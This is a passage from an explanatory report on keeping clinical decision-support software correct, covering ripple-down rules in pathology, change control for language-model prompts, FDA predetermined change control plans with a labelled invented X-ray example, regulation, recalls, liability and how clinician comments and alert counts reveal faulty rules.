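The edit rate may also be misleadingly low, because pathologists can't edit reports they don't read. If the 1.5% is a share of all reports, and pathologists read only a fifth of them, they may have changed as many as 7.5% of those they read. The unread reports were presumably easier, so they probably had a lower error rate, but the edit rate doesn't measure errors in them.

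Laboratories still use the method widely. Pacific Knowledge Systems became Beamtree in 2021, and its product, RippleDown, interprets over 100 million cases a year, according to Beamtree's *FY26 Annual Results* (2026). The company has served laboratories in about 25 countries. In May, Beamtree (2026) still described RippleDown as "rule-based", and its *BMT FY26 Full-Year Investor Update* (2026) lists RippleDown among the products the company will keep investing in. In Australia and New Zealand, the software produced 72.2 million automated reports in a year, and laboratories released 95% of reports, on average, without a manual check, according to Beamtree's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). These figures come from the vendor. They show that laboratories find the product worth paying for, but they don't measure whether its comments are correct.

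### Who decides that a comment is right

The 2006 study counted a comment as accurate if the pathologist was happy with it. Nobody compared the comments with an outside standard or with what happened to the patients. This is partly a matter of principle, since Compton argues that the system should capture the expert's judgement of the case. But a pathologist with a mistaken belief will then build a system that repeats the mistake and still scores well. The cornerstone check has the same limit, because it protects all earlier judgements from accidental change, including any wrong ones.

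Two laboratories used the software for the same field, but one ended up with about 1,000 rules and the other with about 9,300. The second laboratory may have wanted much more specific comments, or it may have written narrower rules and so needed more of them. The two may also have disagreed about the medicine. Without an outside standard, no one can tell which laboratory's patients got better advice, or whether the extra 8,300 rules made any difference to them.

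Experts disagree about which reports are safe to release unread. Compton (2013), in *Auto-Validation with RippleDown®*, a paper he wrote for the company, cites two evaluations of a rival program called Valab. Laboratory experts reviewed the same reports, and the share they would have released ranged from 75% to 95%. Compton thinks they differed over when a referring doctor needs advice, rather than over which results were errors. He may well be right, but by the strictest expert's standard, about a fifth of the most lenient expert's releases would still be premature.

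The arrangement in 2006 was also less direct than the argument for it suggests. When a pathologist disagreed with a comment and edited that patient's report, the software put the case in a queue. The person who built the rules reviewed the queue and could decline to add a rule. The current product uses the same process. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *Knowledge Builder Guide* (2021) describes a "rejected" list of cases whose comments someone changed, and the rule-builder picks cases to fix from that list.

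This is a real second check when different people do the two jobs. An edit that is hasty or reflects one doctor's taste changes only one report. (At an edit rate of 1.5%, pathologists would have edited up to 95,000 reports in the 29 months, far more than the number of new rules. One rule can settle many edits, so the gap isn't a measure of how often the rule-builder rejected a change.) But the queue is a check only on whether the protocol needs changing. Nobody but the rule-builder has to look at the wording of the new rule, which takes effect immediately, according to the guide. In a small laboratory, one pathologist may do both jobs, and then even the need for a change is checked only by the person who made the edit.

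Some checking happens after the change. In the guide, reports that the expert hasn't yet allowed the software to release unread go on a list, so a person normally sees a new comment first. Compton says the expert watches how often a comment goes through unaltered, then sets a release level for it, such as 95%. The software picks the remaining 5% at random for someone to read. If a comment at that level later becomes wrong, about 19 reports will go out unread, on average, before a person sees one. A rule that removes a warning may be harder to catch, because the report without the warning could be one that the expert approved for release long ago, and it would presumably go straight out.

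Compton's group also worked on making the software flag cases it was likely to get wrong, the subject of *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*. In one version, which Richards describes, the software kept a profile for each comment of the values seen so far in patients given that comment, and warned the pathologist when a new patient fell outside it. This approach is attractive because it directs attention to unfamiliar cases, whereas a random sample would mostly contain familiar ones. The software also produced silly warnings, such as ones about the ovulatory status of male patients, until people wrote more rules to suppress them.

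Responsibility is clearer in a laboratory than in most places that use diagnostic protocols. The pathologist signs the report, sees thousands of similar ones and writes rules for that laboratory's patients. RippleDown comes with no clinical content, so the customer's own experts answer for every rule. Beamtree is certified to the medical-device quality standard ISO 13485, but the certification covers how the company makes the software, not whether any particular thyroid rule is correct. A referring doctor also reads the comment before anything happens to the patient. None of this is true of NHS Pathways, where advisors pass the advice straight to callers and no single doctor is responsible for everyone an edit would affect. Compton's argument applies to a hospital's own sepsis rules, for example, only to the extent that someone there knows the medicine, sees most of the cases and answers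 for the result.

### Whether the safeguards carry over to language models

Ripple-down rules depend on conditions that a computer can evaluate exactly, so the software can identify which stored patients to display, and the advice for everyone else stays the same. Instructions for a language model are not limited in this way. If a clinic adds a sentence about thyroid cancer to the prompt of a tool like Penda's AI Consult, the model receives that sentence with every patient's notes, including those of a child with a cough. The advice for the child will very probably not change, but nobody can prove this from the prompt, and retraining the model would give even less assurance.

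Cornerstone cases are still useful here, in a weaker form. The clinic can store each case that prompted a correction and use the collection for regression tests. It has to re-run every case because the software can't identify which ones the new sentence will affect. If the model's answers vary, it has to run each case more than once. Someone also has to judge whether two differently worded answers give the same advice. Even if every stored case passes, that is only evidence about similar patients. The expert can still undo a change to a prompt by restoring the old text, unless the supplier has replaced the model in the meantime.

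Developers can partly restore the limit on which patients a correction affects by testing the condition outside the model. Ordinary software could check for a low TSH, a thyroxine prescription and a diagnosis of thyroid cancer, and add the extra sentence to the prompt only for patients who have all three. The child's prompt would then be unchanged. The model might still misapply the sentence to some of the patients whose prompts include it.

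Two systems from 2026 go further and turn corrections into rules or programs. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes one that answers questions about clinical trials. Its developers simulated expert corrections to 299 questions by supplying the right values, and the system used these to write and validate 24 small programs for deriving facts from the trial data. On 1,201 other questions, the share of fully correct answer tables rose from 52.6% to 68.5%. To check that the system hadn't just memorised answers, the developers repeated the exercise with corrections from half of the trials, and accuracy on the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. The simulated corrections were all correct, which can't be assumed of clinicians' corrections. The developers keep a validation record with each learned rule and require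 an expert to approve it, so they haven't adopted Compton's immediate release.

The other system, *RuleChef* (2026), has a language model write rules that people can read and edit. The model answers a case itself only when no rule applies and the user has allowed it to. It is instructed to generalise from the corrections and to "fix or replace" rules that perform badly. This should produce far fewer than 16,558 rules, few enough for a newcomer to read. However, while adding a ripple-down rule leaves older rules unchanged, RuleChef's model may rewrite them. A correction about one patient can therefore change the advice for patients who have nothing in common with that one. A laboratory that worked this way would have to re-run its stored cases after every correction, and would still lack the guarantee that patients outside the new rule's conditions keep their old advice.

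## The case for approving kinds of change in advance

A company that sells diagnostic software to American hospitals often can't change it the same day, as a laboratory can with rules it writes itself. If the software is legally a medical device, the company needs the FDA's permission to sell it, and usually has to apply again before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The most common application is the 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA aims to decide these within 90 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. A developer that retrained a model every three months on images that doctors had corrected would finish each new version at about the time the FDA decided on the previous one.

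The FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, written with its Canadian and British counterparts, acknowledges that authorisation may not keep pace with the development of these devices. SAGES, an American surgeons' society, warns in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (2026) that regulation could become a bottleneck that keeps improvements from patients. Both favour agreeing beforehand on the kinds of change, the tests and the limits. The FDA reviews a plan setting these out once, and the company can then release any change that follows it.

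Besides saving time, advance approval can guard against leniency. People who review a finished update know how much work went into it and may be tempted to excuse a disappointing test result. They have less room to do that if the company and the FDA set the pass mark before anyone had a result. Researchers register in advance which outcomes a clinical trial will measure, for much the same reason.

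In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise such plans for all kinds of devices. The FDA published guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, issued in August 2025, recommends the same three parts.

### What a plan contains

A predetermined change control plan is optional. A company that wants one submits it with the application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. If the company and the FDA can't agree on the plan, the company can withdraw it and still get the device authorised. The FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) covers the details.

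In the "description of modifications", the company lists every change it intends to make. For each change, it states whether people will make it or the software will update itself, and whether it will go to all customers or only to particular sites. The staff advise companies to keep the list short and specific. The standard example is retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, with the same kind of input. A company might also plan to accept images from another make of scanner, or to have the device authorised for a subgroup of the original patients once there is enough data on them.

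The "modification protocol" describes the methods the company will use for each change to manage the data, retrain the model, test the result against pass marks and deliver the update. The staff recommend a table that links each planned change to its methods, so that a reviewer can see whether any change lacks a test.

In the "impact assessment", the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. It compares every modified version with the unmodified device. If each version were instead compared only with the one before, and allowed to be up to five percentage points less sensitive, four updates could all pass and leave the device 20 percentage points less sensitive than it was originally.

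The FDA also recommends that the label state that the device has a plan. After each update, the company should add to the label what changed, how well the device now performs, what data it used and how it will tell users about changes, for instance through a version history. Doctors need this information because an update can change a device's weaknesses. A radiologist who knows that the software misses small nodules near the heart will check there, and needs to know if an updated version misses them somewhere else instead.

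Before releasing a change, the company must check that the change is in the description and that it followed the protocol and passed the tests. If either check fails, the ordinary rules apply, and the company will probably need a new application. Changing the plan usually requires one too, so a company can't just lower a pass mark after a version has failed.

### An illustration: retraining on corrected X-rays

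The software and figures in this example are invented. A company sells a program that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on adults' chest X-rays. Radiologists mark the images they think the program got wrong, and the company wants to retrain the model on them.

In its description of modifications, the company proposes to retrain up to four times a year on corrected X-rays of adults and to send each new version to every customer. Under the protocol, two other radiologists have to agree with a correction before the image enters the training data. The company also keeps a locked test set, which nobody may use for training, of 1,000 X-rays from hospitals that supply no training data. Of these, 400 show a collapsed lung and 600 don't. A new version has to reach three floors:

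- a sensitivity of 90%, which means finding at least 360 of the 400 collapsed lungs;
- a specificity of 88%, which means correctly clearing at least 528 of the other 600 X-rays;
- a sensitivity of 80% on the 40 collapsed lungs in the set that come from bedside X-rays, which hospitals take when a patient is too ill to move.

The floor for bedside X-rays comes from the impact assessment. If radiologists send in few corrections to bedside images, retraining could make the program better on ordinary X-rays but worse for the sickest patients.

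| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity on bedside X-rays | Release under the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% (368 of 400) | 90% (540 of 600) | 85% (34 of 40) | Already authorised |
| Spring | 94% (376) | 89% (534) | 85% (34) | Yes |
| Summer | 96% (384) | 86% (516) | 90% (36) | No, too many false alarms |
| Autumn | 94% (376) | 91% (546) | 60% (24) | No, too many misses at the bedside |

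The autumn version beats the original on both overall figures. Without the bedside floor, the company could have sent every customer a program that misses 16 of the 40 collapsed lungs in very ill patients. The summer version is a harder case because it finds 16 more collapsed lungs than the original but raises 24 more false alarms, a trade some hospitals would gladly accept. The company can't make that trade under this plan, but it can retrain the model again or ask the FDA to authorise the new balance.

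Some bad versions will also pass by luck. A version with a true sensitivity of 88% has about a one in eight chance of finding at least 360 of these 400 collapsed lungs. If the company tried five such versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be nearly half. The real chance would be lower, because versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. The company could limit the number of attempts, or apply the floor to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. The second option would require a larger test set, because the original version's lower limit is only about 89%.

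The company can't use the plan to make the program look for pneumonia as well, however well the new version performs, because that is a new intended use and needs a new application. Reading children's X-rays would almost certainly need one too, since FDA staff said that planned changes should generally keep to the patients and conditions for which the agency authorised the device. They gave the example of an imaging system that uses a drug to highlight possible cancers. Under its plan, the manufacturer could retrain the software to work faster, but it needed a new application to use the system with a different dose.

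A locked test set also causes problems when medical opinion changes. If specialists redefine a disease, some stored answers become wrong, and a model that has learned the new definition may fail the old test. Approval in advance therefore works best while everyone agrees on the right answers. When that agreement changes, someone with clinical authority has to decide on the new answers, and the company will probably have to go back to the FDA.

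### An update under a real plan

The program Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that its manufacturer, IMVARIA, which employs some of the paper's authors, made under a plan. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses the first version.

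The team ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study behind the original authorisation. The new version found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The plan required only that the new version have a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and be no more than ten percentage points worse than the original on either.

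An update can meet these modest requirements without helping anyone. Both versions found only about 12% of the patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of normal, so the update did nothing for people with early disease. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the same 300 patients isn't an independent test. If the company uses them again for a third and a fourth version, it will become more likely to pick a version that happens to suit those patients.

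Plans are still uncommon. Of the 168 AI devices from 2024 covered in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 had one, and more than half of those were in radiology.

### Software that needs no plan

Some decision support isn't legally a device, so its makers need neither a plan nor permission to sell it. Congress created this exclusion in 2016. The FDA published a new interpretation on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

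1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets those professionals review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

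A calculator for Wells' criteria should qualify easily, because the doctor can see every point in the score. Fibresolve fails the first criterion. Penda's AI Consult would be harder to classify if someone sold it in the United States. It works from written notes and advises clinicians, so its status would probably depend on whether they could really check the reasons for its advice.

The most important changes in January concerned the third criterion. In 2022 the FDA treated software that gave a single, specific recommendation as a device. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the new position "a bit confusing", because the FDA still holds that a specific diagnostic output fails the criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways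 from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that developers have to judge for themselves when a single recommendation is appropriate.

The FDA also stopped treating use in time-critical decisions as a reason to fail the third criterion, according to the National Law Review. A sepsis alert, for example, may now fall outside the device rules, unless it analyses a continuous signal from a bedside monitor or fails for some other reason.

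In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) of the University of Maryland argue that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. They are cautiously enthusiastic about what AI could do for patients who struggle to see a doctor, but they see two gaps in safety. A tool that works on its own and calls a doctor only for difficult cases has to recognise those cases, and they think AI is much worse at this than at medical exams. They also worry about how AI passes a case to a doctor, because a tool can show all its reasons, as the fourth criterion requires, and still make the important one hard to notice. They want studies of both problems, and they want companies to share the data, because otherwise careful review may not happen until patients have been harmed.

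Their worry about tools that work alone has less to do with the new guidance than they imply, because the exclusion covers only software that advises health professionals. A chatbot that diagnoses patients directly doesn't qualify. Their broader point does hold for tools that advise doctors, and it applies to later versions as well as the first. A company outside the device rules can change its model or prompt at any time without telling the FDA. A hospital that wants notice of changes, test results or the right to keep the old version has to get them into the contract.

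Others thought the earlier rules were too strict. Craven (2025) reports in *Gottlieb* that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb objected to the agency treating some AI tools inside patient record systems as devices, arguing that this could conflict with what Congress intended.

### The European Union and the UK

In the EU, organisations called notified bodies certify most diagnostic software under the 2017 medical device regulation, and a manufacturer must return to them before making a substantial change. The EU's AI Act has a provision similar to the FDA's plan. If an AI system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment don't count as "substantial modifications", so they don't require a new assessment.

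That provision is one of the Act's rules for high-risk AI, which the EU has postponed. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices. For now, changes to diagnostic software in the EU fall mainly under the device regulation.

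Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency helped write the principles on change control plans with the FDA, but they aren't law. The two NHS standards on clinical risk assessment apply more directly to a hospital in England. DCB0129 covers the makers of health software, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use it. A hospital therefore has to assess the clinical risk of a change for its own patients, even if the manufacturer has already assessed the change.

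### What recalls reveal about authorised devices

Few of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised have evidence that they help patients. The title of a 2026 article, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, gives the count. A change control plan doesn't supply this evidence, because the minimum standards it sets are usually for accuracy on stored cases.

Recalls offer some evidence about safety. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within about 15 months of authorisation. The recall count comes from Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. The FDA's definition of a recall includes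 repairs such as software fixes, so the recalled devices didn't necessarily leave the market.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a reported study had about three times the recall rate, but other differences between the devices probably explain some of this gap. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, devices with no information had a recall hazard 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true difference could be large or nil. They still counted this as evidence of higher risk because their threshold was an 80% probability.

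In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 devices and linked 60 to recalls. MedTech Dive reported that the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. If faults tend to appear soon after a release, hospitals should watch a device closely after each update as well as after installation.

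None of this settles whether approving changes in advance is safe. Ren and colleagues didn't compare devices with and without plans, and their data end in August 2024, when few devices had one. A recall also depends on somebody noticing the fault. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports about AI devices in the FDA's adverse event database between 2010 and 2023. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, and none recorded where the event happened. The researchers also point out that the FDA's reporting categories suit a broken machine better than a program that works poorly for one group of patients. An update that made a program slightly worse for such a group could easily go unreported.

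### Who answers for a hospital's own edit

The plans and the recalls both concern changes and faults for which the manufacturer is responsible. Hospitals also change software they have bought, for example by moving an alert's cut-off or adding a drug to a list. If one of these changes harms a patient, the patient may have a claim against the doctor who followed the advice, the hospital that made the change or the company that sold the software.

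Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, analyses a case under Australian law that resembles the carvedilol case described earlier, in which a doctor acted on a false alert and prescribed a second beta blocker. In Prictor's version, the vendor makes the error and the patient dies. Prictor concludes that a court would probably find the clinician in breach of duty, because decision support is meant to assist a doctor's judgement and few respected colleagues would testify that relying on it absolutely was competent practice. The patient's family would find it harder to sue the developer for negligence, because they would first have to establish that the developer owed the patient a duty of care.

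Prictor cites a survey in which 93% of chief medical information officers reported at least one malfunction in their decision support. The better known such faults become, the harder it is for a doctor to argue that harm from one was unforeseeable, even if someone else wrote the rule and the doctor could not inspect it.

Prictor leaves aside the hospital's liability, which becomes important when the hospital makes a local edit. If the hospital introduced the fault, the vendor can argue that its own product was sound, and the patient's lawyers will ask who at the hospital approved the edit and how they tested it. Under EU device law, anyone who modifies a device so that it may no longer meet the legal requirements takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Choosing a cut-off within a range that the vendor provides probably doesn't count as such a modification, but retraining the vendor's model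 on the hospital's own corrected cases probably does, unless the vendor has included that kind of local change in its own assessment.

Compensation law in the EU is moving the same way. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive, which treats software as a product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. The original manufacturer can also be liable for failing to provide an update needed for safety, which might include leaving a dangerously outdated cut-off in place.

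In any of these disputes the court will need to know what the doctor saw on the day. The vendor's version number isn't enough if the hospital has made its own edits, so the hospital has to keep a dated record of each edit and who approved it.

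## Whether clinicians' reports find real faults

To find faults in a protocol, committees, laboratory rule-builders and manufacturers with approved plans rely heavily on the clinicians who receive its advice. Clinicians' comments are short, sometimes rude, and mixed in with remarks unrelated to the software, so it isn't obvious that they are worth reviewing.

### Checking the comments against the charts

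A student researcher at Partners HealthCare noticed that some of the reasons clinicians typed when they overrode alerts were furious. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, then checked systematically whether such comments pointed to real faults. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 of the organisation's rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of those drew ten or more comments. The researchers randomly selected up to 50 comments for each of the 120 rules, or 4,868 in all. One researcher checked the comments against the patients' charts and the rule's logic, and another reviewed the conclusion about each rule.

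They called a rule "broken" if it had produced at least one alert contrary to its stated logic, and "improvable" if it worked as written but ignored something important in the chart. They found 62 broken rules and 13 improvable ones, and nothing wrong with the other 45. The 75 faulty rules made up 27% of all the rules in use.

One of the broken rules warned doctors about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium is low. A clinician had typed "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3", K being potassium, and 4.3 is a normal level. The alert turned out to appear whenever the laboratory had stored a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a sample spoiled by burst blood cells. After the repair, the alert appeared 474 times a week, down from 977. The comment had told the reviewers only that the warning was false. They had to examine the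 rule to find out why. (Whether clinicians are right about the remedy, when they propose one, is a separate question.)

One misfire among 50 sampled comments was enough for a rule to be labelled "broken", so the label sounds worse than it is. But 27% is a minimum for the share of faulty rules, because nobody examined the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. The figure also comes from a single organisation. A more recent and much smaller case is consistent with it. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes eight malfunctions in one alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The team traced their causes mainly through clinicians' feedback and chart review.

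### Which comments to read first

The 120 rules had received 36,369 comments, more than most hospitals could check against charts. Aaron and colleagues therefore tried three ways of ranking the rules to see which would put the faulty ones near the top.

The simplest method was to divide the number of comments on a rule by the number of times its alert had appeared, on the theory that clinicians comment more on bad alerts. Another method used a list of words, phrases and punctuation that suggested irritation. The researchers started with a few of these, looked for more in the comments that matched, and dropped any that mostly matched harmless remarks. A rule's score was the share of its comments that matched the list.

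The last method was a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that learns from labelled examples. One of the researchers read ten comments for each rule and marked each as worth investigating or not. The program then worked out how often each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, appeared in the two groups. For a new comment it calculates

score of a group = share of all comments in that group × frequency of word 1 in that group × frequency of word 2 in that group × …

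and chooses the group with the higher score. If "already" were ten times as common in comments worth investigating, its presence would multiply the odds by ten. (The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of each other, which they aren't.) A rule's score was the share of its comments that the program marked as worth investigating.

| Ranking method | Faulty rules among the top 20 | Area under the curve |
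|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 12 or 13 | 0.5 |
| Comments per alert | 8 | 0.487 |
| List of irritated words | 16 | 0.723 |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Ranking rules by their number of comments was no better than ordering them at random, probably because clinicians also use the comment box to record ordinary clinical reasons. Irritation in the comments predicted faults much better. The classifier found only one more faulty rule in the top 20 than the word list did and took much more work, and the organisation dropped it. Its staff now get a daily email of all the comments, with the irritated ones highlighted.

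These scores may overstate how well both successful methods work. The researchers built the word list from the same comments they tested it on, and the person who labelled comments for the classifier also did the first check of each rule. A current language model would presumably sort 25-character comments better than either method, but someone would still have to check the chart.

Strong language in a report doesn't mean the fault is large, either. One clinician typed "NOT ON CYCLOSPORINE" with 26 exclamation marks about an alert to order blood tests for patients taking that immune-suppressing drug. The alert was also appearing for patients who used only cyclosporine eye drops and didn't need the tests. After the team excluded the eye drops, the alert appeared about as often as before.

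### Comment boxes and feedback links

The study by Rubins and colleagues gives a better idea of how many comments clinicians leave. It covers Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt from 1 January 2019 to 1 June 2022. (The paper lists this as 30 months, but the dates are 41 months apart.) Alerts appeared about 47 million times, and clinicians typed 623,270 comments when overriding them. Each alert also had smiling, neutral and frowning face icons that opened a feedback form. Clinicians left 2,639 comments through the form, about one for every 18,000 alerts.

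The links were rarely used, but each comment was emailed to the informatics team immediately, with the user's name and a number identifying the patient's visit. Override comments arrived in a summary the next day. The links let the team stop the accidental antidepressant alert described earlier within four hours, after 2,042 encounters. Someone also reported the fault to the ordinary help desk, but that report took longer to reach the team. The team thinks that without the links it would have lost hours or even a day.

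Two of the researchers sorted a random sample of 100 comments from each channel:

| What the comment was about | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A reason for making an exception | 22% | "Patient discharging today" |
| An alert that should not have appeared | 19% | "Lab results were not abnormal" |
| An alert shown to the wrong person | 14% | "Not on primary team" |
| A false alarm because the software could not read the relevant information | 12% | "Verbal with patient" |
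| An acknowledgement, or information the alert had asked for | 10% | "Will send text" |
| General frustration | 8% | "STOP SHOWING ME THIS. STOP." |
| A suggestion for a better display | 6% | "It would be helpful to also provide the date if possible" |
| A misunderstanding of the alert | 6% | "No home meds to reconcile" |
| Praise | 5% | "Nice display of what triggered the BPA" (the vendor's term for an alert) |

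The shares add up to 102%, presumably because of rounding. About 39% of the comments described an alert that appeared wrongly, reached the wrong person or needed a better display, all of which the organisation could try to fix. The false alarms from unreadable information are harder to fix, because a rule can't check a conversation that nobody recorded.

The typical comment is probably less useful than this table suggests. The sample has equal numbers of override and feedback comments, but clinicians left 236 times as many override comments, and Rubins and colleagues thought the feedback links gave a clearer signal. The researchers also didn't count how many comments led to a repair. They describe four successes, chosen as illustrations.

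Clinicians sometimes misunderstand what the comment box is for. Some typed their passwords into it, so the organisation had to add a filter. Others responded to an alert about patients with metal implants by leaving clinical messages, such as "implant is MRI compatible", which the staff who run the scanner never receive.

Reading every comment is also a lot of work. Mass General Brigham's team spent about an hour each working day on override comments, plus half an hour on closer clinical review when needed. The team received roughly 440 comments per working day, so the hour allowed about eight seconds for each. It had two physicians trained in informatics, four application coordinators and two data scientists, and Rubins and colleagues acknowledge that other organisations might struggle to copy this setup.

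### Ratings of a language model's advice

Penda Health made feedback on AI Consult easy by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each response. In the study by Korom and colleagues, which Penda ran with OpenAI, the model's developer, clinicians rated 19,493 of 155,450 responses, or about one in eight. At the two American organisations, clinicians clicked a face to rate about one alert in 7,000. Much of the difference is probably because Penda was introducing a new tool in a small network, with a colleague at each clinic encouraging people to use it.

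Clinicians gave a thumbs up in 94.5% of their ratings. About 13% of ratings were thumbs down in the first two weeks, while Penda was still adjusting the prompts, and the weekly thumbs-down rate then stayed between 4% and 7%. The fall is consistent with the improvements Penda was making, but it could also have happened because dissatisfied clinicians stopped rating.

Reviewers can't tell from a thumbs-down what to change. Rubins and colleagues had the same problem with frowning-face ratings, and their teams investigated only those that came with a comment. At Penda, the more specific complaints came from an anonymous survey, which 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool answered. One wanted the tool "updated with Kenyan guidelines on disease management" and named meningitis, heart attack and hypertensive emergency (a dangerous surge in blood pressure). Another asked for advice that took account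 of locally available drugs. A third complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicines down.

All 36 also said that AI Consult had improved the care they gave. People who like a tool can still know where it goes wrong, so a high approval rate is a poor reason to stop asking them about faults. When the clinician asked for Kenyan guidelines, the prompt already included a summary of relevant ones. The summary may have left out those three conditions, or the model may not have followed it. Someone would have to read the prompt and the responses together to tell which.

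Penda also sent staff to every clinic to watch clinicians work. The staff found that responses often arrived too slowly to be useful, which testing before the launch had not shown. Engineers then reduced the average response time to below three seconds.

### Alerts that fail to appear

Clinicians report the faults they see, so their reports are much worse at revealing missing advice. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital that show the difference. After one software upgrade, the system issued hundreds of thousands of spurious reminders, including suggestions of mammograms and cervical smears for a two-month-old boy, and many users reported the fault immediately. Users also quickly reported an alert that recommended aspirin and similar drugs for heart patients already taking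 them, although staff needed several weeks to find the cause.

The other two faults stopped alerts from appearing. One alert reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires. Somebody, apparently by mistake, added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without filling in the values, so no child could meet them. The alert was off for 850 days. The researchers estimate that it would otherwise have appeared about 177,000 times, often more than once for the same child. The matching alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working. The researchers found the fault only when they drew graphs of how often each alert had appeared.

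The other silent alert recommended yearly thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. In November 2009 the hospital's code for the drug changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their doctors still received the alert. New patients weren't due for a test until they had taken the drug for a year. The number of alerts therefore fell so gradually that nobody noticed. One of the researchers discovered the fault in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration.

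The 93% figure that Prictor cites comes from a survey of chief medical information officers in the same paper. The figure should carry less weight than it often does, because it represents 27 of only 29 people who answered an email to a professional mailing list. Still, 24 of the 29 said they had learned of malfunctions from users, while 9 mentioned system testing and 6 mentioned reviewing performance reports. None was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users.

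Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions in Wright and colleagues' 2018 collection from 14 American sites. Staff or researchers found 17 from data on how often alerts appeared, and 5 from override comments. These proportions partly reflect where the researchers looked, since they analysed alert counts at only four organisations and override comments at one. In 18 of the 68 cases, an alert failed to appear when it should have. At one hospital, a connection fault blocked all advice on whether scans were appropriate. The advice normally appeared more than 1,000 times a day, but the hospital received no complaints during the four days it was missing. Automated monitoring detected the fault.

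In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017), Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues examined five years of counts of how often 226 alerts appeared at Oregon Health and Science University and found 21 suspicious patterns. Four were real malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and they couldn't classify the other nine. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions. In one, staff had forgotten for two winters to switch back on a reminder to give patients flu vaccine before they went home. In another, an alert had begun appearing at least twice as often as before, so even extra alerts can go unreported.

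A computer can do some of this searching. Kassakian and colleagues tried control charts, which factories use to detect when a process has changed. The chart flags any month in which an alert's count is more than three standard deviations from its monthly average. For counts like these, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, so an alert that averages 100 a month would be flagged below 70 or above 130. Other tests look for signs of slower change, such as eight readings in a row on the same side of the average. The charts detected 18 of 19 patterns that an expert had found suspicious by eye, but also flagged 44 alerts that the expert had considered normal. The charts also need a steady history, which only 154 of the 226 alerts had.

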